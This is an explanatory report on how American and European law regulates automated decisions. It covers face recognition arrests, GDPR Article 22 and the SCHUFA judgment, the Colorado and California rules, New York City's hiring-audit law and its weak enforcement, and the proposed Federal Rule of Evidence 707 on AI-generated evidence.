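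This is close to parallel construction, because the police use a permitted method, the line-up, to reach an answer they already have. Laperruque finds the same practice in traffic stops of drivers flagged by software for suspicious movements or finances. Those drivers learned the real reason for the stop only by asking questions or going to court. Even the disclosure laws in Washington and Maryland work only if the detective tells the prosecutor that face recognition was used.

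Nobody knows how many face recognition searches American police run. Clearview's chief executive said in 2023 that they had made nearly a million with its software alone. Dividing the fifteen known wrongful arrests by the number of searches doesn't show how often arrests that follow a search are wrong, because most searches probably never lead to an arrest. Fifteen is also a minimum, since it includes only people who found out about the search and could prove their innocence. It would leave out someone with no alibi who took a plea deal, for example.

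The number of correct arrests is just as uncertain. New York's police received 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019 and produced 2,510 possible matches, but did not report how many were correct. For years the department said it knew of no wrongful arrest resulting from a match. Then in April 2025 its officers arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. She had picked him from a photo line-up that followed a face search, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described.

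## Decisions that may not be left to software alone

Most police policies forbid officers to arrest somebody on a face recognition match alone. The European Union applies the same idea to organisations in general. Since May 2018, Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. France had a rule of this kind in 1978, and a 1995 EU directive extended it to the other member states.

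### Article 22

The regulation gives two examples of significant decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human involvement. An organisation can't avoid the rule by having someone approve the software's decisions without reviewing them. In guidance from 2018, European data protection authorities said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

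An organisation may still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Although Article 22 is worded as a prohibition on reliance, for many companies it therefore works as a right of appeal. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

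### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, estimates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the estimates to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

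If that was right, nobody owed OQ an explanation. The lender's staff made the decision, so it wasn't solely automated, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. But in December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

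The judgment makes a credit agency's legal position depend on what its customers do with the score. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". A lender that refuses 95 per cent of low scorers surely draws strongly on the score, and one that accepts half of them probably doesn't, but national courts will have to decide the cases in between.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or judge, who weighs the secret against the customer's rights.

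### Looser rules in Brussels and London

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This matters for lenders, because critics can argue that automation isn't "necessary" when a loan officer could read the file. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change.

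Britain has already gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, if they tell people and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement" and lets ministers make regulations about what that means.

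### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), the legislature postponed it to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it in April 2026. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the lawsuit was still pending in October, although the state had repealed the act it challenges.

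The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. It covers software whose output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law can therefore apply even when a person makes the decision.

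California's regulations, whose compliance date is also 1 January 2027, have a much higher threshold for coverage. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a company's reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations also exempt most small companies and all nonprofits, while Colorado's law has no such exemption.

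Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a trivial factor. Under one, an output was trivial if it had only a "trifling" effect; under the other, it could count as trivial if independent information had played a significantly larger part. Both included a presumption that the software influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the result was consistent with it.

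Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the October draft adopted the looser definition and kept the presumption. Crenshaw objects that the presumption penalises accurate tools, because by design it will catch a trained reviewer who agrees with the software for independent reasons. That overstates the problem, because a company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. The company should bear the burden of proof because a rejected applicant has no access to its files. EPIC, a privacy group, complained at the same stage that the draft gave companies too many ways to avoid responsibility.

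### One loan under three laws

Suppose that a woman applies to a finance company for a $15,000 personal loan. A credit agency's software estimates a 14 per cent chance that she will default. The company's usual limit is 10 per cent, and it refuses her. Whether each law covers the refusal depends on what the loan officer did:

| Loan officer's part | Article 22 | Colorado | California's test |
|---|---|---|---|
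| None | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sees only the estimate and nearly always follows it | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Studies payslips and bank statements, then refuses | Probably not covered | Presumed covered, but the company can rebut this | Not covered |

The California column mostly does not apply to this loan, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, including most of what a lender collects for a personal loan. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers data that California's rules exempt.

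If the officer only followed the estimate, the applicant's rights differ a lot from place to place. In Europe the company needs one of the exceptions, and she can demand that a person reconsider. In Colorado the company may refuse her by software alone, but within 30 days it must explain the software's role and tell her how to correct her data. She can also ask for a reviewer who considers the underlying evidence and "does not default to the system output", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can correct a wrong income figure but not the 14 per cent estimate, because the law exempts predictions and scores from correction.

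The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would let a lender add the information Colorado requires to the federal notice instead of sending a separate one.

In California, if the regulations applied, she would get a notice before the company used the software, and either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who could reverse the decision.

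None of the three tests works well if the loan officer privately pastes the application into a chatbot and asks whether to lend. The company's records would show an ordinary human decision. Colorado's law also excludes tools used solely to summarise information for administrative review. A summary that leaves out the applicant's explanation for a missed payment could lead to a rejection even though the tool produced no score.

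### Health insurance denials

A human decision can involve very little review, as American health insurance shows. In March 2023 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a month. A program checked whether each treatment was on Cigna's list of accepted treatments for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a doctor could reject the claim in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file.

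Cigna replied that the system handled simple, cheap claims and sped up payments, and that nobody lost care because the review came after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill, though. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, proposed that Colorado presume general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law whenever a person retains full authority, even if that person refers to the output. Cigna's doctors had full authority over each claim, which shows the weakness of this proposal.

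California responded with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Insurers may use software to approve treatment, but only a licensed doctor or other competent professional may deny, delay or change it on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the patient's medical history and what the patient's doctor recommended. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Requiring a doctor to make each denial would not by itself have stopped Cigna's practice, because a doctor signed each one. The duty to consider the patient's history might have stopped it, and a regulator could easily check compliance using the insurer's logs of how long each file was open.

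Appeals catch some of the errors. In 2023 private insurers in Medicare, the federal programme for older people, denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, a health policy research group. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of those, at least in part. People probably appeal the clearest mistakes, so the reversal rate for all denials would be lower, but it is unlikely that nearly all the denials that nobody appealed were correct.

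### State v. Loomis

Courts have faced the same question about their own decisions. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges connected with a drive-by shooting. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned this before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company that sold COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighted its factors.

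The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn about its limits, including that it is based on group data and that some studies had found it overstated the risk posed by minority offenders.

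When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, the judge who had sentenced him said the sentence would have been the same without the score. An appeal court can check that a judge listed other reasons, but a judge can cite the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record in nearly every case. The judge may also not know how much the score affected the sentence. Colorado's test has the same problem, because a lender can defend itself by showing that the other information in the file supported the same decision.

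### How well people overrule software

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that most relied on people to judge when a machine's advice is wrong, which the evidence suggests they do badly. Green also argued that the requirement makes matters worse because it lets agencies adopt faulty tools and, if something goes wrong, blame the employee who approved the output.

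Later experiments mostly support the first point. In a 2025 experiment reported by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from software. They were about as likely to follow advice from a program that discriminated as from one designed to be fair. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of MIT combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, particularly at making decisions. Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

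Studies of real decisions also find that some reviewers improve on an algorithm's recommendations. The economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90 per cent of the American bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10 per cent did better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave a child welfare hotline wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though they did not know about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they had information that the score had missed.

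This supports the requirement in Colorado's law that a reviewer look at the primary evidence. One version of the August proposals would also have counted in a company's favour a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the software's output. That safeguard is sensible because someone who has already written "approve" needs a reason to change it.

Real review is expensive. A lender with 200,000 applications a year would need about 67,000 hours of work, or roughly 40 full-time staff, to have a person spend 20 minutes on each. If the lender refused 60,000 people and 5 per cent of them appealed, the appeals, also taking 20 minutes each, would need 1,000 hours, less than one person's working year. Reviewing only appeals is affordable, but it helps only people who know they can appeal and have the time to do it.

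### Someone to answer for the decision

Supporters of these rules can accept most of this evidence, because accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of an employer whose software accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer treats a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. But people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers, so an accurate forecast doesn't establish that the applicant lacks diligence. An appeal lets the applicant tell someone about circumstances missing from the data. It also gives a court a person to question who can't blame the decision on the software.

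That argument depends on a reviewer who can change the result and has a reason to. A reviewer who must get through hundreds of files a day has neither the time nor the incentive, yet the company can still describe its process as human. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. Mukundan and colleagues similarly want institutions to state what they take a score to show about a person, what evidence supports that claim and what they will do if the evidence fails. These requirements would catch a bad tool before it was used on anyone, but regulators would need the time and expertise to assess the evidence.

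Courts sometimes find that human review of a software decision was only nominal. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge. Another Dutch court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give drivers the information they were owed.

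### Fines

Under the GDPR, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 22. Actual fines have been much smaller. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after it automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and couldn't give him a proper reason. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for similar failures. Italy's authority imposed a larger fine of €5 million on the food delivery company Foodinho in 2024, partly because the company's system suspended riders automatically.

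The German authorities penalised companies for failing to explain their decisions, not for leaving them to software. An authority can use a company's letters to the customer to prove that the company gave no explanation, but it needs internal records or a witness to prove that a reviewer approved a decision without properly considering it.

Colorado's law looks weak by comparison. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and rejected applicants can't sue under it. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. Crenshaw reports a promise to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". A careless lender has almost no chance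 of being punished for a first offence.

Older laws may constrain automated decisions more effectively. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that its automated lending models had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Fair-lending law applied to the models' results, so the attorney general didn't have to show how much any employee had relied on the models.

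## Audit and notice duties for hiring software in New York City

The case against Earnest concerned how the lender's software treated different groups of applicants. New York City requires employers to have their hiring software audited for such differences and to publish the figures, but it sets no limit on how large the differences may be. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have tried to find out how many employers comply.

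### What an employer must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool, and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess, at least ten business days before using it. A general notice on the careers page is enough for job applicants.

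The notice has to explain how to request another form of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. A candidate who objects to the software may therefore have to apply elsewhere.

The employer is responsible for the audit, even if it rents the software. A vendor may commission one audit for many customers, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on that audit only if it contributes its own data. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors.

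Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

The auditor's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the software selects most often. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women to the interview stage. The selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is

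20 / 30 ≈ 0.67

Under the federal four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination and is a reason to investigate. To reach 0.80 here, the software would have to pass 48 women. The rule is only a rule of thumb. If the software passed 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women, the ratio would be 0.83, although it would reject women two and a half times as often as men.

Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor finds the median score and compares the share of each group that scores above it. The city's rules include a worked example of a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. But the example has only 12 Asian women, three of whom score above the median, and a fourth would raise the ratio to 0.44. The method is also a weak check on an employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent, because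 two groups can be equally likely to score above the median but very unequal at the top.

An employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.33 could keep using it without breaking Local Law 144. The city told employers in 2023 that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although ordinary discrimination laws still apply. The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, and do not show whether high scorers do the job better.

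### Deciding that the law does not apply

The City Council wrote the law for tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, then limited that phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the software's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

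Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023), a law firm's account of a public hearing on the draft rules, reports that many speakers focused on this narrowed definition.

Two hypothetical employers could buy the same program and have different duties under the law. The first bases 40 per cent of its decision on the program's score, 30 per cent on an interview and 30 per cent on a work sample. The law covers this employer because the score counts for more than any other criterion. The second gives the score and the interview 35 per cent each and the work sample 30 per cent. Its score does not outweigh every other criterion, so the law does not require it to have the program audited or to notify applicants. Colorado's test of material influence would probably cover both employers.

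Few employers use exact percentages, and a recruiter who sees a score next to a résumé can't say precisely how much each counted. The employer itself judges how much the score counted and doesn't have to file that judgment with anyone. The law also covers only people who have applied for a particular job, so it doesn't cover software that searches a résumé database and chooses whom to invite to apply.

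### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (2024) was the first systematic attempt to measure the law's effect. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

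Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5 per cent) had posted an audit, 12 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

This doesn't mean that 95 per cent were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may have hidden the report so well that a trained student couldn't find it, and a missing notice may have gone out by email. Others may never have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. An outsider can't tell which of these explanations, lawful or unlawful, applies to a given employer. The researchers called this "null compliance", because they could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't.

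The employers' replies suggest that the law's definition of covered tools did much to limit its reach. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One posted an audit report but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that contained ratios below 0.80. Employers with good results seem to have been more willing to publish, so the reports can't show how biased hiring software in New York is.

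Withholding a bad audit report can be rational for an employer. Withholding it risks a fine under the city's law, but publishing it may give a federal investigator or a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence for a much larger claim. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. If an audit cost a hypothetical $20,000 and the city charged the maximum fine for every day, an employer concerned only with the audit's cost would comply if the chance of detection were above about 3.7 per cent. An employer that expected a bad result to lead to a lawsuit would comply only if the chance of detection were much higher.

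The number of published audits has since risen to at least 116 by November 2024. That is still small for a city with so many large employers, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate without a count of the tools in use.

### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective".

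DCWP relied mostly on complaints and received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's blog post, reports two complaints in two years. DCWP told the City Council that it had not received a significant number and would keep to an "education-first approach".

The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public information line, and asking about hiring software. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

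Better call handling would not have produced many more complaints. The city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and any notice they received. Applicants whose employers posted no notice usually can't supply any of this, which makes the worst violation of the law the hardest for its victims to report.

DCWP itself reviewed 32 companies for violations and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company might have broken the law.

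The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. Timko and Schmidt explain that DCWP took the 32 from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU, of employers that had published bias audits. The review therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply, and could not detect an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing. Even among these companies, the auditors found roughly one potential violation for every two companies.

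DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because DCWP had done little to look for violations. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified.

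### A new commissioner in 2026

The department has since gained a more aggressive leader, Sam Levine, who directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and took over early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a larger budget and staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

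There are no known fines under Local Law 144 in 2026, though some may have gone unannounced. DCWP has proposed rules on AI chatbots and hidden fees this year, but it has not announced a change to the definition of a hiring tool. More investigators could still help enforcement, because the department can subpoena records, and an employer's instructions to recruiters would show how much weight recruiters give a score.

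### Did the law change anything?

One reply to these findings is that the law worked before anyone enforced it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* quotes Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, who had heard that some employers stopped using AI in hiring. Paradox.ai, which sells recruitment software, said many clients had raised concerns. One employer that replied to the Cornell researchers used these tools elsewhere but did not use them for New York jobs, in order to comply with the law.

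These accounts are plausible, but they come from a lawyer, a vendor and one employer, and nobody has counted the tools that employers dropped or repaired. It is also not clear that applicants gained. Recruiters who replace the software don't have to publish their own selection rates. Schulman's clients worried that without the software they would reach fewer candidates from under-represented groups, especially in private equity and investment banking, where firms have often hired through alumni networks and word of mouth.

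A wider definition of what the law covers might have made New York's disclosure duty more effective, since 23 employers said they were exempt and two employers with the same software can have different duties. But it would not have changed the behaviour of the employers that accepted they were covered, paid for an audit and still didn't publish it. The disclosures that did appear were also of little use to applicants. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. *Null Compliance* judged that none of the 13 different reports it collected explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

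The city could address employers' silence by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. A missing filing would then be a violation that an official could spot from a list, and a false statement would give investigators a specific claim to disprove. Employers would still have some room to interpret the definition of a covered tool, but they would have to commit to an interpretation.

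Other states have mostly moved away from audits. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) reports that Colorado and Connecticut chose to require notice to applicants without audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a different approach in Illinois, where since January 2026 it has been a civil rights violation to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring. An Illinois employer can't avoid liability by arguing that its recruiters gave a score only 35 per cent of the weight if the score still produced a discriminatory result.

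Connecticut's law, whose hiring provisions take effect in October 2027, may also weaken the incentive to hide poor test results. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. An employer that tests its software, finds a ratio of 0.67 and fixes the problem would have a reason to show the court its report.

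## Machine-generated evidence in American courts

An employer that offered test results for its hiring software in court would normally call an expert to explain them. A federal judge would check the expert's methods before the jury heard the testimony, and the other side could cross-examine the expert. If the employer offered only the software's output, no federal rule would clearly require either safeguard. The judges and lawyers who draft the federal evidence rules have been working on this gap since 2023, and on the separate problem of recordings that AI may have faked.

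*Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes the two problems by whether the parties agree about the source. Acknowledged AI evidence is material that both sides accept as the output of an AI system, such as a sharpened copy of a blurred video, and the usual dispute is whether it is reliable. Unacknowledged AI evidence is material that one side presents as genuine and the other calls a deepfake, a fabrication made with generative AI. The court then has to determine where the material came from.

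### The test for experts

Federal courts take their test for scientific evidence from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, over their children's birth defects. The lower courts had rejected their experts under the *Frye* standard of general acceptance, which an early lie detector had failed in 1923. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye*, and that the trial judge must decide whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid. It suggested asking whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what the technique's error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who aren't scientists, such as engineers.

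Rule 702 now contains the test. The party offering an expert must show that each of four requirements is more likely than not satisfied:

- **(a)** The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- **(b)** The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
- **(c)** The testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- **(d)** The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

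Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so it also covers an AI program that an expert uses to reach a conclusion. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, pointed out that a party can offer a program's output without an expert. The party can file a certificate under Rule 902(13), which authenticates computer-generated records without a live witness, or call somebody who "pressed the button" but doesn't know how the system works. The committee's example was a face recognition match. A police policy that treats a match as a lead restricts arrests, but it doesn't by itself keep the match out of a trial.

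The other rules offer limited protection. Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but this is a test of authenticity, so the judge only has to find that a reasonable jury could believe the process is accurate. The hearsay rule, which generally bars witnesses from repeating out-of-court statements, applies only to statements by people. In an abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives an extreme example: no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. A sensible judge would probably exclude that testimony under Rule 403, which covers evidence whose risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, but the rule leaves this to the judge's discretion.

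### Rule 707 and a sharpened video

In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for public comment. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, gives the proposed text. When "machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness" and "would be subject ...", a court could admit it "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)". The rule would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments".

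A Washington State murder case, *State v. Puloka*, involved the kind of evidence the committee had in mind. The defence wanted to show jurors a phone video of a shooting outside a bar, sharpened with a commercial AI program. The sharpened version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so the software had added roughly fifteen of every sixteen. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, usually by averaging nearby ones, but an AI program predicts them from patterns in its training footage and may draw a plausible hand where the camera recorded only a smudge. The videographer who sharpened the video didn't know what footage the program was trained on. In March 2024 the judge excluded the sharpened version under *Frye*, which Washington still uses, because forensic video analysts did not accept the technique.

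The defence in *Puloka* offered the videographer as an expert, so Rule 707 would not have been needed there even if it had been in force. Suppose that in a federal trial the defence instead called the bystander, who testified only that she had filmed the original and run it through the program. An analyst who redrew the blurred frames by hand and told jurors what they showed would be giving an expert opinion, so Rule 707 would apply. The judge would then work through Rule 702:

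- **(a)** A clearer view of who raised a gun would help the jury, as long as the detail is real.
- **(b)** The facts are a short, dark, blurred clip. If it never captured the man's hand, no method can recover it.
- **(c)** The defence would need tests of the program. Somebody could film the same scene with a good camera and a bad one, sharpen the bad footage and count how often the result differs from the good footage.
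- **(d)** The defence would have to show that the bystander used suitable settings and that the tests had included footage like hers, taken at night from a similar distance.

The bystander could not answer any of the technical questions, so the defence would almost certainly lose unless it could rely on published tests. The outcome would be the same as in *Puloka*, but under Rule 707 the output of a program that passed good tests could be admitted before forensic analysts accepted the program.

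### The objections to Rule 707

The public could comment from August 2025 until 16 February 2026, and the committee held two hearings. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported more than 70 written comments. According to the minutes of its May meeting, 59 arrived by the deadline, of which three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Read literally, it covers faxes, emails and data that police copy from a phone, none of which involves a machine drawing a conclusion. The exemption for simple instruments didn't solve this, because it was unclear which instruments counted as simple.

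The Justice Department's representative told the committee that the rule was unnecessary because the problem had yet to arise in court, and because judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. Federal defenders disagreed, reporting that such evidence was already coming into their cases. Their example was Cellebrite, a tool that police use to extract data from phones. A plain copy of a phone may need no expert, but if police feed the copy into an AI tool that infers who a suspect's key contacts are, the tool is doing an analyst's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor advising the committee, added that under the present rules a judge could admit that inference through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny. Her argument is the better one, because Rule 611 lets a judge ask for an expert but doesn't require it, and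 a defendant whose judge doesn't ask would have little ground for appeal.

Some opponents feared that the rule would lead parties to offer more AI evidence without an expert. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), a statement from a pro-business legal group, praises the rule's goals but argues that its text would encourage unreliable evidence. The worry is reasonable, because a judge who might now insist on an expert could read a rule headed "without an expert" as permission to proceed without one. The committee replied that a party that chose a machine over a live expert would face the same reliability test, which is usually impossible to pass without an expert.

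Others disliked borrowing Rule 702 at all. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January hearing, one witness objected that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to fit models and algorithms. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, answered that under separate standards, the same program's output would face one test if an expert presented it and another if no expert did.

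### The May 2026 redraft

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed with the published version, preferring a redraft that applies to "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. The redraft sets out the four requirements in full and requires a party to give reasonable notice before using AI evidence. It also addresses the concern about missing experts by ordinarily requiring the party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court may accept other proof only "in exceptional circumstances". The expert could explain the system to the judge without ever appearing before the jury.

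A draft note to judges lists factors to consider, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to the system. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude a result that nobody can explain, unless an expert can describe the system's training and point to validation studies with a low error rate. Few modern AI systems can be explained step by step, so without this exception the rule would exclude accurate systems along with bad ones.

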